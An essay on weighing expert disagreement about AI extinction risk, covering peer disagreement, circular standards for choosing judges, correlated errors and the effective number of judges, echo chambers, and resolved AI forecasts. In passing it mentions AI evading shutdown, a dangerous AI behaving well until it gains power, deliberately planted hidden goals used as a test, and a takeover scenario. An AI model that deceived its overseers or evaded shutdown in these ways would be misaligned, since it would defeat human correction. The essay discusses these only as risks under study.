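Disagreeing with someone repeatedly can itself be a reason to distrust them, but only under certain conditions. Christensen compares people to almanacs, of which 99% are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost always wrong. Suppose you are sure that yours is a good one, and a stranger's contradicts it. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the books' errors are independent, the chance that the stranger has a bad almanac is 20% after one disagreement, 86% after two and more than 99% after three.

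This works only if the questions are separate. If all three answers come from the same table in the book, three disagreements are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance stays near 20%. In Field's survey, beliefs about AI tended to go together, so someone who disagrees with you about AI's goals will probably disagree about the off switch too. A long list of disagreements about AI is therefore much weaker evidence that someone reasons badly than a list about unrelated subjects.

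Elga's argument also doesn't help a layperson who has no settled views on these issues. Ann distrusts Beth because of conclusions Ann has reached herself. A newcomer who adopts Ann's low opinion of Beth has already taken Ann's side on the other questions, and so can't present the choice of Ann as neutral.

### Whether the principle protects absurd views

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects to the view that equally capable people who disagree should always settle on the midpoint between their views. He thinks it gives too little weight to the original evidence. In one of his cases, the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%, and they compromise on 80%. It would be strange if their bad judgments became reasonable just because they had compromised.

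Christensen agrees that 80% is not a reasonable estimate, but thinks the principle survives because taking account of other people's opinions is only part of forming a good judgment. The two people have responded properly to each other's opinions but are still misreading the rest of the evidence.

Another worry is that, if we can't use our own reasons against an opponent, we will have to respect absurd views. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his breakfast waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man rejects almost everything other people believe, including that they are sane, so they have hardly any undisputed facts for showing that he is less reliable than they are.

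Christensen prefers a rule under which people move towards an opponent's view only as far as they have independent reason to think the opponent reliable. Nobody has such a reason in this case, so nobody has to change their mind. If people instead had to move towards an opponent's view unless they had independent reason to think themselves more reliable, they would have to take the man in the hat seriously.

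The independence principle therefore doesn't require a panel to include every alarmist. An organiser can exclude people who rely on a prophecy, whether it predicts that AI will kill everyone next year or that AI will be safe, because they have no relevant credentials. Geoffrey Hinton is different because unconcerned researchers already accepted his expertise before he became concerned.

Kelly is also right that people who have examined the evidence shouldn't disregard what they found. Someone who finds a mistake in a worried judge's argument can reject that argument and explain why. But one judge's mistake doesn't justify excluding everyone who reached the same conclusion, since others may have reached it through different arguments.

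### When only the answer can test the instrument

Scientists sometimes face a similar circular problem. Harry Collins described one in *Changing Order* (1985), drawing on his years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. A good detector registers waves when they are present, but the physicists disagreed about whether any waves strong enough to detect were reaching the Earth. They needed a good detector to settle this, but couldn't tell which detectors were good until it was settled. Collins called this the experimenter's regress.

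A circular standard does no harm when people already know what success looks like. Someone who builds a powerful laser, for example, can see whether it burns through concrete. There is no similar test for who is a good judge of the risk of human extinction, so people are tempted to rate judges by their answers.

By the mid-1970s most physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins argued that the experiments alone did not force them to, and that they also relied on things like the experimenters' reputations. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they had good reasons to reject it. Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings, because of a time-zone mix-up, were about four hours apart. That was a mistake whether or not gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, so even his supporters could recognise it. His critics had also tested their detectors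 with artificial pulses, although Weber objected that real waves might look different.

Later physicists used artificial signals more systematically. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO project secretly added an artificial signal to its data, and their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. A comparable test for judges of AI would give them several models, some secretly trained to have a dangerous goal, and see who could identify those models. Weber's objection would apply here too, because a planted goal might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

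### Climate scientists and the counting of papers

A standard can favour one answer to a disputed question without mentioning the question. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) compared researchers who were convinced that people are causing global warming with researchers who were not. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study examined 1,372 researchers, of whom 908 had published at least 20 papers on climate. Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reported its finding that 97–98% of the most active researchers accepted human-caused warming.

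Anyone can apply a 20-paper minimum without deciding who is right about the climate, but it removed about 80% of the unconvinced researchers, leaving 93, according to Scientific American. Together these figures imply that it removed only about 10% of the convinced ones. The unconvinced fell from roughly a third of the list to a tenth.

This looks like the partial filter described above, but the unequal rates don't prove that the standard was unfair. If the unconvinced published little because they knew little about the subject, the minimum worked as intended. If journals had rejected their papers because of their conclusions, the publication count would only reflect the journals' opinion. Reweighting the list would not show what climate scientists as a whole thought either, because the original third depended on who had signed public statements.

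Anderegg and colleagues answered their critics on the blog RealClimate in August 2010. They said nobody had produced data showing that journals suppressed dissent. They added that their counts came from Google Scholar, which includes journals open to dissent. They also cited evidence that doesn't depend on journals. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream climate scientists. This supports the explanation that the two groups differed in expertise.

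More doubtfully, the team classed everyone who had helped write a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as convinced without asking them, assuming that anyone who rejected its main conclusions would probably have stepped down. If that is true, being an IPCC author is not a neutral credential, because people who disagree give it up. But the team got much the same result when it counted only people who had signed statements, and a separate survey found 97% agreement among actively publishing climate researchers.

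A later study, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019), has a clearer flaw. It compared 224 published climate contrarians with the 224 most-cited climate scientists in its data, and found that the scientists had published 3.8 times as many papers. But it chose the contrarians for their opinions and the scientists for their citations, so a large gap was almost certain. An average group of mainstream climate scientists would also have done badly against the most-cited 224. The study's *Addendum* reasonably defends citations as the usual measure of academic authority, but that doesn't justify using them to choose only one group.

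Citations can also depend on a paper's conclusion. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025) examined estimates of the economic damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, and found that five journals tended to cite papers with higher estimates, while none favoured lower ones. Another test suggested that authors preferred to cite lower estimates, so the bias was not all in one direction. The study does not address whether people cause warming, but it shows that citation counts aren't automatically neutral.

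A count of papers on AI risk could be biased in either direction. Reviewers who find talk of extinction silly would reject papers by concerned researchers, and a journal run by AI risk specialists might reject papers by unconcerned ones. Climate scientists could check their consensus against temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases, but people who count AI experts have much less to check the result against.

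### Concern as a conclusion and as a commitment

Critics of concerned judges can fairly object to people whose views no evidence could change. But concern can also result from evidence. An engineer might read reports of AI agents breaking into real systems, raise her estimate of the risk from 2% to 15%, and only then become afraid. Discounting her estimate because of that fear would penalize her for the conclusion she reached.

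A judge who has decided that AI will kill everyone might treat every bad act by an AI system as proof and every good one as deception. An unconcerned judge can be just as closed-minded if he blames every incident on a badly built test and takes every month without an incident as proof of safety. Neither judge's opinion is evidence about AI, because it would be the same however AI systems behaved.

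A judge may be right that a particular observation proves nothing. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it had power, good behaviour now is weak evidence of safety. Asking a judge in advance what would change her mind is more revealing. The participants in the adversarial collaboration answered that question, and their answers show that both groups were open to changing their minds.

A fair comparison of those answers uses odds instead of percentage points. The unconcerned group would move from 0.1% to 1% if METR reached its finding about evading shutdown, which is a change of less than one point but multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about ten. The concerned group would move from 25% to 6% if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, which divides the odds by about five. Each group was open to some evidence that the other would ignore. But both groups were only predicting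 their own reactions, and people may be more stubborn when the evidence arrives.

### Tests for a circular standard

One test of a standard for judges is whether people chose it before they knew whom it would favour. Grace's list of conference authors does well on this test, because both sides could have approved it before anyone answered the survey. The opinions of AI leaders without rationalist ties were already well known when Newport suggested listening to them. He may have had good reasons, but a reader can't tell how much the expected answer influenced his choice.

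It also helps to imagine the judge reaching the opposite verdict. A critic who dismisses Dario Amodei's warnings because Amodei runs an AI company should ask whether they would also dismiss his reassurances. Someone who cites Geoffrey Hinton's Turing Award as a reason to believe him has to give the same credit to Yann LeCun, who shared the award and disagrees with Hinton about the risk.

Finally, a judge should be able to change her mind about AI risk without losing her standing. If only unworried experts counted, Hinton would have qualified in 2022 but not a year later, although he knew no less about neural networks. He would have been excluded just when his opinion had become most informative. Likewise, a specialist who studies AI risk for ten years and decides that it is tiny should still count as a specialist.

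The table applies these tests to some standards people use in the AI dispute. The answers in the third column are judgments about how supporters would probably behave.

| Standard | Can people apply it without knowing a judge's view? | Would its supporters keep it if the verdict were reversed? | Does a judge who changes sides still pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at the main AI conferences | Yes | Probably | Yes |
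| A good forecasting record | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Not being a "doomer" | No | No | No |
| Giving the risk a high probability | No | No | No |
| Having studied the arguments on both sides | Yes, with a fair exam | Probably | Yes |
| A post at an AI risk institute | Mostly | Doubtful | Only while the institute keeps her |
| No ties to rationalists or effective altruists | Yes | Doubtful | Usually |

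A standard that passes these tests is a good one only if there is also some reason to think that people who meet it are more often right. A rule that admits only experts whose surnames begin with the letters A to M would pass all the tests, although surnames have nothing to do with judgment.

The last row of the table, disqualifying people for their social ties, is the hardest to assess. A critic can check someone's social ties without asking what she thinks about AI, but the rule would still remove many concerned specialists and very few unconcerned ones. It would be fairer if it covered every close group that shares an opinion about AI, including unconcerned engineers who have spent their careers together at one company.

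## How much agreement counts when opinions share a source

Excluding everyone in a close social group discards whatever its members know, but counting each member as a separate witness overstates how much evidence their agreement provides. If a hundred people say that AI could kill everyone, and all of them got this view from the same few authors, their agreement counts as at least one opinion but far fewer than a hundred. The same is true of a hundred engineers who got the opposite view from the same few colleagues. How much either group's agreement counts depends on how likely its members are to make the same mistake.

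### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a large group can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, each voter has the same chance above 50% of being right, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

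It is hard to know whether AI experts meet the first condition, that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 experts independently judged whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and each had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time.

The assumption that voters err independently is also doubtful, even for voters who never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that can lead voters to the same error, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even a hot courtroom. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other's votes, but they will still tend to make the same mistake if they all heard the same convincing liar.

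Suppose the evidence voters share is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, which averages to 60%. The majority of a large group will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its reliability stays at about 80% however many more voters join.

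### The effective number of judges

A similar limit applies when people give estimates instead of votes. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If n equally accurate judges all have this correlation with one another, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from a smaller number of separate judges:

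effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure the typical size of an error. If one judge's error has variance s², the average of m independent judges has variance s²/m. The average of n correlated judges has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and setting the two equal gives m. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965). *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same formula for experts who state probabilities.

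For 100 judges with r = 0.3, the effective number is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7 = 3.3.

A correlation of 0.3 between two people's errors can be hard to notice. If each person answers 40% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of the questions. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 23%.

| r | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Upper limit |
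|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If equally accurate judges make errors with a pairwise correlation of r, their combined opinions are worth at most 1/r independent opinions, however many judges there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low". Ten judges with a correlation of 0.05 provide more evidence than a thousand with a correlation of 0.3, so agreement within a small group can count for more than agreement within a large one.

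Grace's 2024 survey, with 1,580 respondents, measures its respondents' opinions fairly precisely. But if their errors about AI risk had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, their combined judgment would be about as informative about the risk itself as that of ten judges whose errors were independent.

Correlation also changes what a listener should conclude when two experts agree. In a simplified version of an example from Kahn, a listener starts out thinking an event is 50% likely, and two well-calibrated experts put it at 70% and 80%. If the correlation between their forecasts is 0.95 even after accounting for whether the event happens, the experts are nearly repeating each other, and she should settle on about 76%. If their information is separate, she should go up to 90%, higher than either expert's figure, because each has evidence the other lacks.

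Real judges belong to different circles, so some pairs are more correlated than others. Suppose the correlation r is 0.5 within a circle and 0 between circles. A single circle of 100 people then counts as about 2 independent judges, but five circles of 20 count as about 9.5. A listener therefore gains far more from one person in a new circle than from fifty more people in a circle she has already heard from.

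### What a follower adds

Goldman's guru, whose followers believe whatever he believes, is the extreme case of r = 1. Goldman proves that such followers add nothing by comparing how likely their agreement is if a claim is true and if it is false. When a leader and a follower both accept the claim, the strength of the evidence for it is

[P(leader accepts it, if true) / P(leader accepts it, if false)] × [P(follower agrees, if true) / P(follower agrees, if false)].

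Suppose a leader is three times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. A follower who always agrees with him adds no evidence, so the combined likelihood ratio stays at 3. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the leader is right or wrong. But if a follower would accept 90% of the leader's true claims and 45% of his false ones, her agreement doubles the ratio to 6. She might manage this by investigating the question herself, or by listening to the leader's reasons and looking for objections he missed.

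The philosopher David Coady disagrees with Goldman about how much agreement counts when people copy a leader's opinion without checking it. His paper *When experts disagree* (2006) defends, with qualifications, giving weight to the number of people who hold an opinion. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he thinks people who are bad at predicting the weather may still be good judges of weather forecasters. If sensible neighbours who know a forecaster's record all rely on her, that is some reason to believe her.

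Suppose a newcomer thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). The forecaster's next prediction then has a 70% chance of being right. If a neighbour would follow a good forecaster 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time, learning that he follows this one raises that chance to 82%. More neighbours who chose her independently would raise it further, but never above 90%, because even a good forecaster is right only 90% of the time. Neighbours who follow her because the first one did would not raise it at all.

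Coady's argument is strong for weather because the neighbours find out whether it rained. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, accepts a similar argument about climate change, since scientists know enough about scientific method and credentials to recognise who is competent. Coady's argument is weaker for AI risk. People who follow Yudkowsky or LeCun can judge how well he argues and whether he foresaw what AI can do now, but they have not seen whether he is right about extinction.

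Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argues that people can depend on a shared source and still provide separate support. If two experts read the same new book and each assesses it using their own knowledge, their agreement is better evidence than either opinion alone. She thinks even someone whose belief rests entirely on another person's can add support, as long as they have considered whether that person is reliable. Lackey agrees that someone who merely repeats another's view adds nothing, but she attributes this to the repeater's irrationality rather than to dependence itself.

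In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge a chick's sex by how it struts, and one woman judges by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the millions say "male" and the woman says "female", an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely. The millions count as one opinion, even if they have never met, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

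Barnett's test is whether a listener could have been certain in advance that two people would agree. It gives credit for checking, as Lackey wants. Suppose a student is right 90% of the time, and a friend who copies her answers catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. When they agree, the answer is right about 95% of the time. Agreement among a hundred such friends would make the answer almost certain if each had a separate chance of catching a mistake, but the chance of a right answer would stay at about 95% if they all overlooked the same mistakes.

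The same problem affects people who check an argument about AI using concepts they learned from its author. Even if they are careful and sincere, they may miss the same errors the author missed.

### Shared teachers and shared evidence

People may agree because they had the same teacher or because they saw the same evidence, and these two kinds of agreement should count differently. If ten scholars translate an ancient inscription separately and agree, their translation is almost certainly correct, although the person who carved the inscription may have lied. If nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement doesn't show that he read it correctly. Shared evidence can mislead everyone, but people who interpret it separately can correct one another's mistakes.

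Agreement alone isn't a sign of dependence either, because people who are good at a subject will often agree. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time. The r in the formula is therefore the correlation between their errors, not their opinions. Otherwise a listener would discount competent judges because they are usually right.

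Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about AI risk because of rapid progress in AI, so their opinions are an example of views based on shared evidence. They could both be wrong if progress is a poor guide to danger, but that would not mean that either had adopted the other's view.

To tell a teacher's influence from that of evidence, we can ask whether students would change their minds if the teacher did and the evidence stayed the same. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration answered a similar question. The concerned group expected to worry much less if certain alignment researchers did, and the unconcerned group expected to worry more if superforecasters did. These answers suggest that people within each group rely partly on the same few judges, or on the same kind of judge. They don't prove blind loyalty, because experts who change their minds have usually learned something.

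### How concerned researchers came to their view

Some of the leading judges who are concerned about AI risk have known each other for years. Dario Amodei debated Yudkowsky in 2013 and also worked closely with Paul Christiano. According to Astral Codex Ten, Amodei said in 2017 that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join, and that Christiano had done as much as almost anyone to promote clear thinking about the problem. The two had also written a paper on AI safety together. Amodei later founded Anthropic with his sister and a dozen other former OpenAI employees. Elon Musk promised $10 million for AI safety work after attending the field's first big conference, in Puerto Rico.

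Anyone who counts Christiano, Amodei and Anthropic's other founders as separate witnesses is therefore counting too many. But their shared history doesn't mean they merely repeat what they heard. Amodei argued with Yudkowsky at length, which people who simply accept a leader's opinion seldom do. That debate was about strategy, though, so the participants may have taken the danger for granted. The gap between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk is better evidence of separate thinking, since Christiano's is only about half of Yudkowsky's, although both are high.

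Other concerned people, such as Hinton and Bengio, came from outside this circle. Nobody has recorded how the respondents to Grace's surveys arrived at their estimates. They may have reasoned from their own work, or absorbed a rough figure from colleagues or the news.

The concerned camp seems to consist of a close circle and a larger number of people with looser ties to it or none. The circle includes many of the camp's best-known members, so someone who follows the debate in the news will probably overestimate how many independent judges she has heard.

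### What unconcerned judges share

Judges who are unconcerned about AI risk also draw their opinions from shared sources, though fewer writers have tried to trace those sources. Many of these judges are engineers with similar training. They are used to finding and fixing faults, and this habit could mislead them all in the same way if a future system hid its faults.

Some experts also share an employer or a source of research money. A dozen engineers at one company who are unconcerned about AI risk may have formed their opinions by talking to each other, and so may a dozen concerned engineers at Anthropic. University computer scientists who take money from technology companies are not a fully independent check on those companies.

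Superforecasters come from different professions, but many share the habit of expecting things to continue much as they have. If that habit fails for AI, nearly all of them may be wrong together. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also revised their forecasts in teams, so those forecasts were not fully independent.

Yet a forecaster's method does not completely determine her answer, as the Samotsvety group's much higher estimates show. A listener could not have predicted someone's figure with certainty from knowing only that she was a skilled forecaster, so by Barnett's test, agreement among superforecasters counts for more than one opinion.

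Reporters have described the rationalists' friendships, marriages and grants in detail, but have paid much less attention to the social lives of engineers who doubt that AI is dangerous. This may make judges who are unconcerned about AI look more independent of one another than they are.

### Echo chambers

Sharing a source does the most harm when people also learn to ignore everyone else. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) separates two problems that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people haven't heard the other side, perhaps because their friends all think alike, and hearing it can be enough to burst the bubble. Members of an echo chamber may have heard the other side many times, but they have learned to distrust it. The community builds up its members' credibility, discredits outsiders and expects members to accept core beliefs that include the reasons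 for distrusting outsiders. If a leader has warned that critics will lie, each new critic seems to confirm the warning.

Some concerned people do behave this way. One participant in an online discussion, for example, applied a test of serious reasoning about the future that discredited nearly all opponents. But Alexander's defence of the warnings in Astral Codex Ten relies heavily on people outside his community, including Hinton, Bengio and the academics in Grace's survey. A member of a strict echo chamber would have little reason to cite them. They all support his conclusion, though, so citing them doesn't show that he would trust an outsider who disagreed.

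The unconcerned show similar signs. Huang told the public that people who warn of doomsday must have ulterior reasons, and Newport called AI companies' staff too weird to act reasonably. Anyone who accepts these descriptions has a reason to dismiss an insider's argument before hearing it. Many researchers in Grace's 2023 survey also blamed concern about future AI mostly on misunderstandings. That may be true of some public fears, but it could also lead researchers to routinely assume that worried people can't know much about AI.

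The adversarial collaboration is the best evidence against calling either camp an echo chamber. Its participants knew most of the other side's best arguments and still barely changed their views, so they weren't simply in bubbles that more information could fix. But an echo chamber, on Nguyen's account, requires distrust of the people making the arguments, and people can reject an argument because they examined it and found it weak. The participants had also agreed to spend weeks talking to opponents, which the most distrustful members of either camp would probably have refused to do.

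Neither camp as a whole fits Nguyen's description well, though groups within each may. An experimenter could test this by giving people an unfamiliar argument about AI and telling a random half that it came from their own side and the rest that it came from the opposing side. The difference in how convincing the two groups found it would show how much they relied on the source. The experiment could also test whether people who call their opponents an echo chamber rely on the source any less, since that label is itself a reason not to listen.

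### Why nobody has measured r

Nobody has measured r, the correlation between two people's errors, for either camp's judgments of extinction risk. Calculating it requires knowing the right answers to many questions, and extinction by 2100 is a single question whose answer nobody knows.

We can't work out r from the range of opinion within a camp either. Suppose a group's estimates typically differ from the group's average by one unit. If the error they all share is typically half a unit, the shared error has a variance of 0.25 and the individual errors have a variance of 1, so r is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the shared error is typically two units, r is 4/5 = 0.8. The estimates would look equally spread out in both cases. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites earlier research that found social influence can bring people's estimates closer together without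 making them more accurate.

Researchers could estimate r on related questions that already have answers, such as when AI would reach certain test scores. They would collect forecasts from many members of each camp, compare them with the outcomes and see how often people made the same mistakes. This would take a lot of questions. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that, if experts can depend on each other in any way, the number of past cases needed to find a nearly optimal way of combining their forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts. Assuming one value of r within each camp would make the task manageable but hide the smaller circles within the camps. People whose errors about test scores are unrelated might also still share a mistake about extinction.

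Another approach is to ask people to estimate the correlation, for example by asking how likely one judge is to have overestimated the risk if another did. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested several ways of asking about correlations between other quantities. Direct estimates of the correlation varied less than estimates from the other methods, and averaging several methods could improve accuracy. In the AI dispute, the people making the estimates would have to come from both camps, since each may think that only its opponents copy one another.

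Researchers could also ask judges whom they had read, whom they had worked with and what first changed their minds, much as De Cruz asked philosophers of religion. If people who share teachers and employers give much more similar estimates than people who share only the published evidence, the difference would suggest how much of the agreement comes from social influence. The comparison would not give r, because friends may have chosen each other for their opinions. But it could show roughly how many separate circles each camp contains, which affects the effective number more than the number of members does.

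## What resolved forecasts show about each group

The outcomes of some forecasts about AI are now known, so a layperson can check whose were accurate. Nearly all of these forecasts concern what AI systems can do, how fast they improve or how much money they earn, rather than harm. They help in judging AI risk only if people who are better at predicting AI's abilities are also better at predicting its dangers.

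### The tournament's first results

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The questions covered subjects such as AI test scores, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
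|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

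The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists expect rapid progress in whatever they study. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI, where progress was faster than either group expected.

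Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

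The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-run risks. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether the best forecasters are worried about AI.

However, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores. The observed correlation would then average 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 169 participants. The questions also mixed AI with other subjects. People who expect rapid AI progress tend to give higher estimates of AI risk, so a score based only on AI questions might have shown a link. But that link could exist because both the forecasts and the risk estimates depend on how fast people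 expect AI to improve, not because worried people judge danger better.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a larger test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey, and it asks the same panel new questions about AI roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so more than half of them study AI's effects or the economy rather than build AI.

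Most of the panel's questions are still open, but AI has progressed faster than many of the forecasts. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

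Superforecasters have changed their minds most. The panel rates AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047, slightly sooner than the experts' 2050. People can evidently accept that AI is moving fast without becoming pessimistic about it, since 70% of superforecasters expect it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

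Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the panel's median dates for when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity doesn't count as beating them, but the superforecasters' date looks the most accurate of the three.

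### The three-scenario question

The panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist will answer 30% for "slow" whether they are almost certain that 30% will choose it or think this only slightly more likely than not. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025, after the blogger titotal had also raised the objection.

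The post's other complaint was that the slowest scenario already included a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. Panellists who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view, and the list may have nudged everyone towards forecasting faster progress. One of the survey's authors replied that "slow" was still the best match for anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

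The objection to the list of options is fair, because a survey should offer people the answer they believe even if it later proves wrong. But the post also called the slow scenario "extremely aggressive", and that judgment now looks wrong. In that scenario, AI systems would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems by the end of 2030. By October 2026, AI systems had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

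### Who foresaw the last 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares his own forecasts and those of several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic about speed, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18.

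Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

Given this ranking, a listener who disregarded executives because they sell AI would have forecast its progress less accurately than one who believed them and allowed for some delay. The executives had an advantage because they could see models that the public couldn't and had some control over what their companies built. But controlling when a product is released doesn't help anyone predict its dangers.

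The ranking may also reflect boldness more than skill, just as the investors who take the most risk earn the most when the stock market rises and lose the most when it falls. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, but if it had stopped, the superforecasters might have come first and the executives last.

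Todd also mistook a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% for a tiny step, as anyone reading them could. Such a rise can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly.

Caution was warranted about the economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or growth by now. This suggests that even people who foresee AI's capabilities can't assume the rest of the world will change as quickly.

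### AI 2027 and its authors' dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025 the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90% that August.

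The scenario was right that AI agents would become useful to programmers while ordinary people hardly used them. It put OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, close to the actual $20 billion. But it overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best model got 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents also overestimated progress on this test. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%.

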